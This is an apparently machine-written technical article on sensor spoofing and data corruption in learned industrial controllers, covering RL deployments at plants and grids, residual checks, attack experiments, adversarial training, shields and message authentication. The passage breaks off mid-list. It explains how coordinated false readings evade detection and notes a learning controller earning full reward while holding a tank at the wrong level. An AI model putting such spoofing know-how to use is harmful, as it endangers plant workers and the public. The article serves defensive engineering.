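# Sensor spoofing and data corruption in AI-driven industrial control

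## Learned controllers and the sensor data they rely on

An industrial control system keeps a physical process, such as a distillation column or a power grid, close to the condition its operators want. It measures the process, compares the measurement with a target, moves a valve or switch to reduce the difference, and repeats the cycle, often within a second. In most plants, an engineer wrote the rule that turns measurements into actions and can explain it. The most common rule is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which computes a correction from the current error, the accumulated past error, and the error's rate of change.

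Plants and grids are beginning to use learned controllers, which learn some or all of their rules for choosing actions from data or from trial and error. The trial-and-error method is called reinforcement learning (RL). The controller acts, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for good results, and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as possible.

PID and learned controllers both get their information about the process only from sensors. If a level sensor reads half a metre low, either kind will overfill the tank. An engineer can calculate in advance how a PID loop will respond to a false reading. But a neural network with dozens of inputs may receive a combination of readings that never occurred in its training, and because engineers cannot predict its response from the design alone, researchers have to measure it by experiment. Sensor spoofing, which means deliberately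 making a sensor or the message carrying its reading report something false, exploits the controller's dependence on sensor data. Ordinary faults produce many of the same false readings.

### One control cycle

A control loop that holds the level of liquid in a tank relies on a transducer near the bottom, a device that turns a physical quantity into an electrical one. In a common design, a thin diaphragm bends under the pressure of the liquid, which changes its electrical resistance. A transmitter converts that change into a standard signal, typically a current between 4 milliamperes (empty) and 20 (full). Corruption can start here with no computer involved. Sediment can block the pressure port, the diaphragm can age, or a technician can enter the wrong range after maintenance. Someone standing next to the tank can also cause any of these faults on purpose. Everything downstream then carries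 the false reading, which encryption can protect from further changes but cannot correct.

The current reaches an input card on a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps and switches. The card turns the current into an integer, and the PLC's program scales the integer into metres and stores the result in memory for other machines to read. A scaling mistake, or an intruder who can write to that memory, can therefore change the level for all of those machines, including the operator's display.

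The reading travels from the PLC across the plant network, where messages can be delayed, duplicated, reordered or lost, and where an intruder can alter them or substitute recorded ones. Many plants also copy readings into a data historian, a database that keeps time-stamped values for years. To save space, historians often store a new value only when the reading has changed by more than a set amount, and they fill the gaps by repeating or interpolating stored values. This is harmless in a monthly report, but a controller that takes its inputs from the historian may act on a value that is a minute old or that no sensor produced. Engineers also draw training data from the historian, so an error there can become part of the controller's rule and affect every later decision.

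The learned controller gathers the readings into a list of numbers, rescales them and computes an action. The action travels back over the network to the PLC, which should hold it within fixed limits before driving the valve. A position sensor on the valve then reports how far it moved, and that reading can be wrong too. The valve changes the flow, which changes the level, and the cycle repeats. Because the loop is closed, one false reading changes the plant's physical state, and the controller's next decision starts from that changed state.

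Sensor data takes a longer path to the controller on a transmission grid. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes RL agents for voltage and line loading in a provincial control centre in East China. Remote sensors send measurements to a supervisory system, which passes them on for state estimation, the calculation of the whole grid's condition from many noisy measurements and a model. The agents respond within tens of milliseconds, but they receive a snapshot of the estimated condition only every five minutes, so a decision can rest on data several minutes old. A power-flow calculation tests each proposed action before it is implemented. This protects against a bad agent much better than against bad data, because the calculation starts from the same estimated condition as the agent. The paper stresses the quality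 of the input samples but describes no method for checking them.

### Where learned controllers run

The best-documented plant is in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from other hydrocarbons with close boiling points. Conventional control had never worked well on one of the plant's distillation columns. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators were adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. The equipment maker Yokogawa trained an RL controller on a simulator built from plant data. Engineers reviewed its behaviour, and then for six months operators read its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS), the conventional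 system that runs the rest of the process. The controller began adjusting the valves directly only after those six months.

Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. After a maintenance shutdown, the trial resumed for most of a year. The controller used about 40 percent less steam than manual control, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. By 2026 it had spent more than four years in routine production, and Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told Yokogawa's user conference that the model had caused no problems.

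All of this comes from the vendor and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global coverage, though the steam figure may well be right. The accounts describe normal operation, and none reports a trial with a false level reading. If a false reading occurs, the protection is conventional: rule-based limits on what the AI may do, the existing alarms and interlocks, and a way for operators to stop the AI and return to the DCS. Sakura said the model "was never the only safety barrier". The DCS is the fallback controller, a simpler and well-understood system that takes over when operators don't trust the learned controller's inputs. Joint government guidance of December 2025 on AI in operational technology calls for similar fail-safes. The plant also has safety instrumentation. A full safety instrumented system is separate, with its own sensors, and brings a plant to a safe state when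 a measurement passes a limit.

Plant staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* recall that during the AI's 35-day run, operators telephoned to ask whether they could stop it because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators have since grown comfortable with it. That is good for production, but once operators expect unusual valve movements, they lose a warning sign that an input has gone wrong.

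In 2025, coordinated RL agents began directly controlling acid gas removal at a second plant, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, according to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025). Yokogawa connected the agents to the plant's existing control system to keep its safety functions. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* described the installation as still under evaluation.

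Grid operators have been experimenting for as long. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* reports a prototype from 2020 in the control centre of a Chinese provincial grid company, Jiangsu Electric Power. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) still called practical deployment "nascent" in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*. Working partly at ISO New England, the region's grid operator, they trained agents on grid models whose line impedances were wrong by up to 20 percent and found that the agents still corrected voltages on the accurate model. This result is encouraging about errors in the model, but it doesn't show what happens when the model is right and the measurements are wrong.

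The clearest example from a live grid is a tool at Swissgrid, the Swiss national grid operator, that determines how much control energy the grid needs and activates it automatically. Control energy is the reserve power that an operator calls on when generation and consumption drift apart. According to Steiner's February 2026 Swissgrid post, *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, the tool began as decision support, but staff hardly used it, partly because it took so long to use. Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid turned it into what the company calls an autopilot, with operators regularly checking the results. Steiner calls the tool AI but doesn't specify which parts were learned from data, so it may be only partly a learned controller.

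Chubu Electric Power Grid in Japan uses AI models to recommend equipment settings, a role the company describes as assisting the system operators. According to Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki (2026), in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control*, the models learned from a year of grid data which settings were best in which conditions. They have made recommendations from live data since 16 May 2023.

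When a learned controller only gives advice, an operator may refuse a strange recommendation. This offers limited protection because the operator's screen usually draws on the same PLC and network as the controller. If both receive a false level of 2.0 metres, the resulting recommendation looks sensible. An operator can catch bad data only by comparing it with another source, such as a second instrument, a field worker's observation, or a sense of how the plant ought to behave. Under direct control, the controller moves the valve without an operator's approval, so the checking is left to software.

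### A tank as a running example

Most of the checks that protect a controller are easier to follow with numbers, so the example here is a single tank with a floor area of 10 square metres. Liquid flows in at up to 0.05 cubic metres per second and out at up to 0.03. The level sensor has random noise with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, the two flow meters are accurate to 1 percent, and all three instruments deliver one sample a second. A learned controller sets the inflow, and downstream demand determines the outflow.

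Liquid does not appear or vanish, so the level $h$ obeys

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{(q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}})\,\Delta t}{A}$$

where $A$ is the area, $\Delta t$ is one second, and $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{out}}$ are the flows during that second. With the inflow fully open and the outflow shut, the level rises 5 mm every second. With the inflow shut and the outflow fully open, it falls 3 mm. With both fully open it rises 2 mm. These are hard physical limits, and they hold whatever the controller has learned.

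They also show how much time a defender has. Suppose the level reading sticks just below the target and the controller responds by opening the inflow fully. The true level then rises 120 mm a minute at full demand and 300 mm a minute with no demand, while the display still shows a level just below the target.

### Kinds of bad data

Engineers classify bad readings by how they differ from the true values. The distinctions matter because a test that catches one kind often misses another.

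| Kind | What reaches the controller | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The true value plus a constant offset | The sensor reads 50 mm low, so the controller holds the level 50 mm too high |
| Drift | An offset that grows slowly | At 1 mm an hour the error is 24 mm after a day |
| Frozen value | The same number, whatever the plant does | Even the usual 2 mm of noise disappears |
| Noise | Random scatter beyond the sensor's normal amount | At 20 mm of scatter the controller may chase the noise with the inflow valve |
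| Dropout | No value, or a placeholder for one | A placeholder of zero looks like an empty tank |
| Replay | Old, genuine readings in place of current ones | An hour of calm operation, natural noise included, while the tank fills |
| Staleness | A reading too old to describe the plant now | A level 30 seconds old can be 150 mm wrong |
| Timestamp shift | The right value with the wrong time | Flow data 10 seconds out of step can upset the balance by 50 mm after the inflow opens |
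| Coordinated false data | Several false readings that agree with one another | Level and flows satisfy the tank equation and are all wrong |

These categories overlap in practice. Many systems hold the last good value when messages stop arriving, so a dropout becomes a frozen value and soon stale data. Replayed readings are also stale, but "replay" means that someone sent them. False data injection is a method of altering measurements on their way to a controller or estimator, and an attacker can use it to produce almost any of the problems in the table.

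Data can become stale without an attack, and such timing faults are easy to overlook because simulators tend to leave them out. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, found this while developing AI-driven voltage controls. In *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady*, the engineer Rachid Darbali-Zamora explains that simulations capture a grid's dynamics but not its communication problems. The team therefore connected the controls to commercial inverters and a real-time grid simulator, and checked whether the controls still worked when messages arrived late or data links slowed. It then ran field trials at two sites in Lubbock, Texas.

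### Residuals, false alarms and missed detections

Most ways of finding bad data compare a reading with a prediction. The difference is the residual:

$$r_k = y_k - \hat{y}_k$$

where $y_k$ is the reading and $\hat{y}_k$ the value predicted for it. In the tank, the simplest prediction takes the previous level reading and adds what the flow meters imply for the second in between. The residual is then never exactly zero, even when every instrument works. It contains the noise of two level readings, which combine to a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.8$ mm. The flow meters add less than 0.1 mm.

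A check raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold in either direction. An alarm on sound data is a false alarm, and a failure to raise one on bad data is a missed detection. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but missed detections more likely. If the noise is normally distributed, a sound reading crosses a threshold of three standard deviations, about 8.5 mm, only 0.27 percent of the time. But at one sample a second, or 86,400 a day, that produces roughly 230 false alarms a day, and the operators will presumably soon switch the check off. At five standard deviations, about 14 mm, a false alarm comes about once in 20 days.

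If the sensor suddenly acquires a bias of 10 mm, the lower threshold misses the jump about 30 percent of the time and the higher one about 93 percent. The check has only one chance to catch it, because one second later the previous reading carries the same bias, the two offsets cancel, and the residual returns to normal. A drift of 1 mm an hour is even harder to detect. It adds less than a thousandth of a millimetre to each residual, so this check will never find it at any usable threshold. A longer memory, a second sensor or a better prediction can help, but each adds delay, expense or modelling effort.

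### Accident and attack

Checking sensor values often doesn't reveal whether a fault or an attack caused an error, because both can produce the same values. Sediment in a pressure port and a malicious change to a scaling constant can both make a level reading 50 mm too low. A failed transmitter and an intruder holding a register constant both produce a frozen value. For the first few minutes the cause hardly matters, since the controller should stop relying on the reading either way.

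How far the check can be trusted depends heavily on what caused the error. Accidental faults mostly affect one instrument at a time, or several that share a power supply or cable, and the resulting errors are unlikely to be physically consistent with the other readings. A fouled level sensor, for example, soon gives readings inconsistent with the flow meters, but an attacker who controls all three signals can make them agree. The 30 percent chance of missing a 10 mm jump is a fair estimate for accidental faults, which do not depend on the threshold, but it does not apply to an attacker who knows the threshold and can choose the size of the error. An assessor should therefore not use a detection rate measured on random faults to estimate how often the check would catch an attack.

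How serious the threat is depends on who can reach the equipment, and that group has grown. On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, a joint warning about attackers who look for poorly protected PLCs exposed to the internet and use AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, to read and write PLC memory. The agencies assess the activity so far as reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. They report no falsified sensor readings and mention no learned controllers. But downstream systems get their readings from PLC memory, so the access they describe would be enough for false data injection. Reading a plant's data for weeks is also how an outsider would learn what normal operation looks like there.

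The targets are in energy, water, chemicals, food and manufacturing, and the agencies stress that attacks on PLCs are not limited to one manufacturer's devices. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) links the warning to earlier US alerts about Iranian hackers and to reports that suspected Iranian state-backed groups had targeted water systems in several US states.

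In this account, the attackers are the ones using AI, mainly to save labour. The agencies write that it sharply reduces the expertise and time needed to build working tools for attacking industrial systems, and that it helps attackers adapt to defences. Defenders could once hope that falsifying a process convincingly would require specialist knowledge of both the PLC and the process. That hope now seems less likely to hold for the PLC. The agencies mostly repeat old advice, which is to know which PLCs the plant has, patch them, keep them off the internet, restrict who can write to them, and watch for connections that shouldn't be there. Their list of targeted models includes safety controllers, which plants use to run emergency shutdowns. This matters for plants like the one at Yokkaichi, which rely on a separate layer of protection beneath the AI.

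## Measuring what false readings make a controller do

Patching PLCs and restricting who can write to them protects every reading at once, but a second transmitter or a better check protects only the readings it covers, so an engineer has to decide which readings to spend money on. In *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues (2011) criticized computer security for concentrating on protecting information and neglecting what an attack does to the physical process. They wanted plants to work out these consequences before investing in the most critical sensors. A simulator is the cheapest place to do this, since an engineer can feed the controller any reading and let a simulated tank overflow.

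### One input at a time

The simulator computes the true state of the plant. The engineer adds a few lines of code that replace one reading with a false one before it reaches the controller. The controller acts on the false reading, the simulator applies that action to the true plant, and the engineer records how the plant responds. The engineer repeats the test for every input and each kind of bad data (such as bias, drift or a frozen value), under several operating conditions.

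Krotofil and Cárdenas (2013), in *Resilience of Process Control Systems to Cyber-Physical Attacks*, ran a test of this kind on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. Eighteen conventional proportional-integral (PI) controllers, which are PID controllers without the rate-of-change term, controlled the plant using 16 measurements. The researchers first simulated the plant under a difficult disturbance, without false data, and recorded each measurement's lowest and highest values. They then held one sensor at a time at its low or high value to see whether the plant would cross a safety limit and shut down. The plant produces all of these values in ordinary operation, so a range check on the sensor would not have rejected them.

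Thirteen of the 16 sensors could shut the plant down. The time this took varied enormously, as a selection from their results shows:

| False reading | Held low | Held high |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 1.8 hours | 0.3 hours |
| Flow of feed C | 0.35 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Flow of feed A | 3 hours | No shutdown |
| Reactor pressure | 8 hours | No shutdown, higher operating costs |
| Purge rate | No shutdown, higher operating costs | No shutdown, more variability |

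A false feed flow reading took about 20 minutes to cause a shutdown, while a false pressure reading took eight hours, even though most people would protect the pressure sensor first because excess pressure can burst a reactor. The direction of the error also matters. The plant shuts down when a flow meter on feed A reads low, but only runs less steadily when the meter reads high.

The duration of the false readings is also worth testing. When Krotofil and Cárdenas falsified the pressure reading for two hours and then left it unaltered for eight, the controllers brought the pressure back to normal within three hours. The simulated plant lacked the override controls that real plants often have, so its shutdown times are probably too short for some sensors. The researchers also warn that a full evaluation would need to test errors of different sizes in each control loop.

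Suppose the example tank overflows at 600 mm above the target. If the level reading sticks just below the target, the tank will overflow after five minutes at full demand and after two minutes with no demand. Any check on the level, including the response to its alarm, therefore has to work within two minutes. The effect of a false outflow reading depends on how much the controller relies on it, which the test will show.

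The engineer should record physical quantities, such as the highest true tank level, the time until the process first breaks a limit, and the amount of spoiled product. Researchers often record lost reward instead, because reinforcement learning software already computes it. But a reward usually combines safety with running costs, so a controller that wastes steam can lose as much reward as one that overfills a tank.

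### Groups of inputs

Under one set of operating conditions, testing 16 sensors at two false values each takes 32 runs, testing every pair takes 480, and testing every group of three takes 4,480. It makes more sense to start with groups that a single event could falsify, such as all the readings that share an input card, a PLC, a power supply or a historian. The plant's wiring and network drawings show most of these groups.

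An algorithm can suggest further groups of sensors. Ye and Tang (2025) used one on a simulated process with two reactors. They scored false data by how far it moved the plant and its estimated state from normal while the measurements still looked ordinary. A greedy algorithm, which builds up a group one sensor at a time, then ranked the measurements by vulnerability.

Within a group, random errors are a poor test. Near any given operating point, a neural network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, so small errors $e_i$ in its inputs change the action by

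$$\Delta u \approx \sum_i w_i e_i, \qquad |\Delta u| \le \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| \quad \text{if every } |e_i| \le \varepsilon$$

where $w_i$ is the network's local sensitivity to input $i$. With 100 equally weighted inputs, errors that all push the same way change the action by $100\,w\varepsilon$. Random errors of the same size mostly cancel and typically change it by about $10\,w\varepsilon$. A controller can therefore pass a noise test comfortably and still respond badly to errors of the same size that happen to line up.

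*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) studies AI agents that relieve overloaded power lines. Researchers trained a second RL agent to choose the false data, and it exposed more significant weaknesses than either random errors or errors calculated from the neural network's gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest.

### Why a learned controller may respond differently

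The most obvious difference between conventional and data-driven controllers is the number of inputs. According to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling systems, a thermostat needs one sensor per zone and a PID loop needs local feedback on the variable it controls, while data-driven methods benefit from more sensors. An RL controller for a single battery may read dozens of values, including humidity and price forecasts. Each input is another way for false data to affect the controller's action, although having many inputs can also reduce the influence of any one.

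Neural networks also differ from PI loops in how they handle combinations of readings that never occurred in training. If the example tank's level reading falls while both flow meters show it filling, a PI loop on the level still applies its usual formula, but a neural network has to extrapolate from its training data. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the weakness of neural networks to this dependence on familiar data. They also point out that a small change in a network's inputs can cause a large change in its output.

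*Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (2020) gives an example of a small input change greatly increasing the error of a virtual sensor, a model that estimates a quantity from other measurements. The researchers altered the network's main input signal by no more than 1 percent, which was within the noise they had observed in the real sensor. On one example, the estimate's error rose from 4 percent to 15 percent.

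The last difference is specific to learning. Suppose the tank's controller earns reward for keeping the level reading near the target, and the sensor reads 50 mm low. The controller then earns full reward for holding the true level 50 mm too high. If it is still learning, it learns to do this more reliably, and an engineer who monitors the reward sees an excellent score. Training on recorded data carries a related risk. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) describes how falsified plant records can lead an engineer to design a controller that makes the plant unstable. The falsified records are hard to spot because they remain consistent with a possible history of the plant.

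### Conventional loops follow false readings too

None of this proves that learned controllers are worse. One false reading could shut down the Tennessee Eastman plant in 20 minutes, and that plant had no learned controller. Conventional control is just as easy to mislead on real equipment. Researchers record attacks on conventional PLCs at the Secure Water Treatment testbed, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) describes 36 attacks there. In one, meant to drain the tank too far, the level reading stayed fixed at 700 mm while the outflow pump ran for 20 minutes. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes a similar case on the same testbed, in which a falsely high level reading keeps the pump running until the tank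 is empty and the pump may burn out.

Direct comparisons of RL and conventional controllers under ordinary sensor noise show no clear winner. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) compared several RL controllers with a conventional optimal controller, and all of them stayed stable under added noise. One RL controller held the output more tightly than any other, while another was noticeably more sensitive to the noise. In *Robust Path Following on Rivers Using Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023), noise pushed a PID-steered vessel less far from its noise-free course than it pushed an RL-steered one, but the RL controller still kept the vessel closer to the intended path. Which controller is more robust depends on whether one measures the change caused by noise or the remaining error. For a plant with a fixed safety limit, the remaining error seems the better measure.

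*Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (2026), a study of computing clusters rather than plants, gives reasons for caution when comparing learned and conventional controllers under false readings. It tested nine predictions that delayed or altered observations would make learned schedulers do worse than conventional ones, and seven turned out false. However, the paper calls that count uninformative because the comparisons were weak, and it concludes that an operator could not rely on any of the three learned methods. Injecting the errors in a different way shrank one of the measured effects by 63 percent.

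Deliberately chosen false data can make the gap much larger. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) simulates two turbines in a line. The front turbine can turn slightly away from the wind so that its wake misses the rear one, which can raise their total power. The researchers trained an RL controller with random noise and constant biases in its readings. They then trained a second agent, an adversary, to minimise the turbines' output by falsifying the controller's readings of wind speed, wind direction, turbine angle and power.

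In the worst case, turbines run by the noise-trained controller produced 39 percent less power than turbines that simply faced the wind. In one run, the adversary made the rear turbine's power read zero, and the controller commanded angles so extreme that they would probably have broken a real machine. The controller's training had included biases just as large, but not several coordinated errors that changed over time.

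A model-based controller given false readings lost its advantage in several cases, but its output fell only to roughly that of turbines facing the wind. In the design Quick and colleagues used, a false wind direction could corrupt the controller's calculation of the best angles, but the turbines still applied those angles relative to the true wind. The researchers say that without this protection the turbines could have turned all the way around. Much of the controller's resilience therefore came from the protection rather than from the model-based method, and an engineer could add the same protection to a learned controller.

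The sensible test for a particular plant is to give the same false data to the learned controller and its fallback controller. If both overfill the tank, switching between them will not help, and money should be spent on improving the level measurement instead.

### False voltages on a distribution grid

Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, measured the harm on a simulated local grid, the IEEE 123-bus network, where a bus is a connection point whose voltage engineers track. They added 20 solar installations and trained an RL agent to control their inverters along with capacitor banks, voltage regulators and batteries. The agent acted once an hour. They counted a violation whenever a bus's voltage was more than 0.05 from the nominal value of 1.0 per unit.

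The false data changed the voltage readings by up to 0.1 per unit and left the agent's other inputs alone. Chung and Zhang calculated the changes from the agent's own network. One method took a single step in a harmful direction, and the other refined the changes over 20 smaller steps. They tested an ordinarily trained agent over 50 simulated days:

| Readings | Mean reward per day | Total violations | Violations per hour |
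|---|---|---|---|
| True | −7.11 | 650 | 0.54 |
| False, single step | −23.34 | 3,000 | 2.50 |
| False, 20 steps | −19.96 | 5,437 | 4.53 |

The 20-step attack reduced the agent's reward less than the single-step attack but caused 81 percent more violations, because the reward also includes penalties for switching equipment and for power losses. Ranking the attacks by lost reward would therefore have identified the wrong one as more dangerous. The 20-step attack also made smaller changes, with about 44 percent of its altered readings reaching the maximum change of 0.1, compared with 92 percent for the single-step attack. Counting violations doesn't measure their severity, since a bus at 1.051 counts the same as one at 1.15.

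Chung and Zhang then used adversarial training, which means training the controller on false readings chosen to hurt it. In general form, the aim is to find

$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{\|\eta_t\|_\infty \le \delta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r\big(s_t,\, \pi_\theta(s_t + \eta_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the controller with adjustable parameters $\theta$, $s_t$ is the true state, $\eta_t$ is the false part of the readings, and $\delta$ is the largest error allowed in any one of them. The reward $r$ comes from the true state. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so training alternates between finding harmful errors for the current controller and adjusting the controller to cope with them. Chung and Zhang let the agent learn normally for the first 1,000 of 9,000 simulated days and then introduced false voltages with a probability of one half.

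The agent trained on 20-step errors had no violations under either attack. The agent trained on single-step errors had none under the attack it was trained on, but 257 under the stronger one. In normal operation, both earned slightly more reward than the ordinary agent.

The adversarially trained agent had no violations with false readings, while the ordinary agent broke a limit about once every two hours even with true ones. Tolerance to false data therefore cannot account for all of the improvement. Chung and Zhang suggest that the false data made the agents trained on it explore more, and if so, part of the gain is better voltage control. Comparing them with an ordinary agent that keeps within the limits when its readings are true would separate the two effects.

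An error of 0.1 is twice the permitted deviation, so a bus voltage that is too high can look too low. If every voltage reading could be wrong by that much, the agent could not tell from the voltages alone which way to correct. It may have learned to depend on inputs that the attack left alone, such as the batteries' charge and the previous equipment settings, or it may have found settings that suit almost any load in the test. The paper doesn't investigate either possibility. The test days came from three load profiles, scaled up and down by as much as 20 percent, and the attacks used the same parameters as in training. A controller that has learned to discount its voltage readings might do well in these tests but poorly on a day with unusual demand.

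The experiment also favours the attacker, who knows the agent's network completely and can alter all the voltages together. The paper describes no plausibility check on the readings before they reach the agent. Voltages on neighbouring buses usually differ by much less than 0.1, so even a crude comparison might have rejected many of the false values. The 5,437 violations are best read as the harm a very capable attacker can do to an unprotected controller. They don't show that a learned controller is worse than a conventional one, because Chung and Zhang didn't test a conventional one, and a voltage regulator that reads 0.1 too high will also turn the voltage down.

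### A battery that charges at the wrong time

Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested RL agents that charge and discharge a building's battery, in a simulation that used recorded data from California homes. With true readings, an agent cut the building's electricity consumption by 12% compared with no controller.

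One set of false readings changed about 99 percent of the agent's decisions, but consumption rose only to 0.91 because most of the changes were small, such as charging a little faster than was best. The researchers then tried to make the agent reverse its decisions, for example by charging when it should discharge. An agent that could choose any charging rate reversed its decision in 95.7 percent of the hours, and consumption rose to 1.24, so the building would have been better off with no controller. Judged only by the number of changed decisions, the two cases would have looked about equal.

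Some of the false inputs behind the 1.24 figure were far outside a real meter's range. When the researchers made the errors smaller and kept them within each input's normal range, the same kind of agent's consumption rose by 8.5 percent of the no-controller level. The range restriction accounted for a large part of the drop, cutting the harm by more than a third. This is encouraging for simple range limits, though some harm remained.

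Broda-Milian and colleagues also tested an attacker who could not read the agent's network but had records of its past observations and actions. This attacker needed larger errors to do the same damage. Random errors of up to 20 percent of an input's range had no significant effect on performance. In *On Deep Reinforcement Learning Security for Industrial Internet of Things*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021) also used observed behaviour to attack a simulated industrial controller. Their attacks succeeded more often as the control model became more accurate, so good performance on true data is no evidence of tolerance to false data. Controller logs also deserve protection, even in plants that regard them as harmless, because attackers can use recorded behaviour to plan an attack.

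### Making the controller itself more tolerant

Adversarial training is the most direct remedy, but its effect on normal operation varies. Chung and Zhang's agents performed no worse in normal operation after the training. Broda-Milian and colleagues' agent performed better under attack than it had without the training, but it used more electricity the rest of the time, which cancelled the reduction in consumption under attack. They advise against the method for this building when the attacker knows the network, but think it could be worthwhile for a hydroelectric plant or a large storage site, where an attack could affect the wider grid. The training helped considerably more against the attacker who had only records.

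In the wind farm study, Quick and colleagues trained controllers and adversaries in turn, each against the latest version of the other. The best controller produced 7.9 percent more power than turbines facing the wind, even in its worst case. But some of the intermediate controllers lost the ability to run the farm with accurate readings, and the researchers warn that repeating the training from different random starting points would almost certainly give different results. An engineer who uses this method should train several controllers and test each one on both true and false data. The computation adds up quickly, since each round took 250,000 simulated steps for only two turbines in smooth wind. Wu and colleagues list the computation required among the main obstacles to adversarial training, and note that networks with the latest defences can still fail against more sophisticated attacks.

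Sensor error limits what a controller can do, however much computing power it has. Suppose the example tank's level reading may be wrong by up to 100 mm in either direction. When the reading is at the target, the true level could be anywhere from 100 mm below the target to 100 mm above it, and the controller must choose one action for that whole range. To be sure the tank never overflows, the controller must keep the reading at least 100 mm below the overflow level, which loses the plant a cubic metre of storage. A second source of information could recover that storage, but training on the same reading cannot.

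For accidental faults, training on simulated failures takes fewer resources and is easier to justify. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) simulated road sensors that fail in bursts, as real ones do. Controllers trained without these failures were very sensitive to even small input changes. Training with the failures slightly reduced average performance, but the controllers still beat conventional signal controllers that received perfect data. During training, a plant can likewise simulate the dropouts and frozen values found in its maintenance records.

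Engineers can also limit how steeply a network responds. A function $f$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$, which means that its output never changes more than $L$ times as much as its input. *Robust Machine Learning Modeling for Predictive Control Using Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks* (2023) applies the idea to neural networks that predict the behaviour of chemical processes, where one way to control $L$ is to restrict the size of the network's weights. In the tank, if 1 mm of level can change the inflow by at most 0.0005 cubic metres per second, a false jump of 20 mm can change it by at most 0.01, a fifth of full flow. This prevents violent reactions, but it does little about a constant bias, because the controller still settles gently at the wrong level. If $L$ is too small, the controller will also respond sluggishly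 to real changes.

In the battery study, limiting an agent to 20 fixed charging levels made it less sensitive to small errors. The errors raised its consumption by 2.5 percent of the no-controller consumption, compared with 8.5 and 10.4 percent for two agents with a continuous range. It also performed about as well as the better of those two in normal operation. With fixed levels, a small error has no effect unless it pushes the decision across a boundary between levels. Sudden swings in demand, however, increased by about the same amount for all three agents. The study does not show whether a distillation column could run well with only 20 valve positions.

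Other designs leave the network unchanged and add a component before or after it. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021) adds a stage that chooses which temperature value to pass to an RL heating controller. The controller is then only as reliable as that choice. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) instead used a shield, a separate component that overrides the controller when its action looks dangerous. They tested it on simulated tasks such as aircraft navigation and could treat the controller as a black box, which would suit a plant that buys its controller from a vendor. In the tank, a shield could close the inflow whenever the level approached the overflow. But if the shield and the controller read the same transmitter, a reading that is stuck low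 will make both fail, so the shield needs its own level switch.

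## Authenticating sensors and messages

A shield with its own level switch can limit the harm from a false reading, but it would be better to stop false readings before they reach the controller. Authentication does this when someone forges or alters a reading on the network. It gives the receiver good evidence that a message came from a particular device and that nobody changed it on the way, but it doesn't show whether the reading is correct.

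Authentication is separate from encryption, which hides a message's contents, so a plant can authenticate its readings and still send them unencrypted. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, interviewed plant operators for guidance it published in February 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, many of them assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, and worried about the effect on monitoring and troubleshooting.

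In April 2026, CISA and four other US departments and agencies published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, a guide to zero trust, the principle that a device should not be trusted just because it is inside the network. The guide prioritizes authentication over encryption and advises that frequently updated process values are often not worth encrypting. Encrypting them may be worthwhile for learned controllers, because an attacker can use recorded readings to plan false ones, as in the battery study.

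### A tag and a counter

MITRE's *Communication Authenticity* (2020), an entry in a catalogue of defences for industrial systems, recommends digital signatures or message authentication codes (MACs). A MAC is a short tag that only someone with a secret key can compute. Suppose the example tank's PLC sends level readings to the learned controller, and only these two devices hold the key $k$.

1. The PLC builds a message $m$ containing its own name, the level (2.013 metres) and a counter (4,711) that goes up by one with each message.
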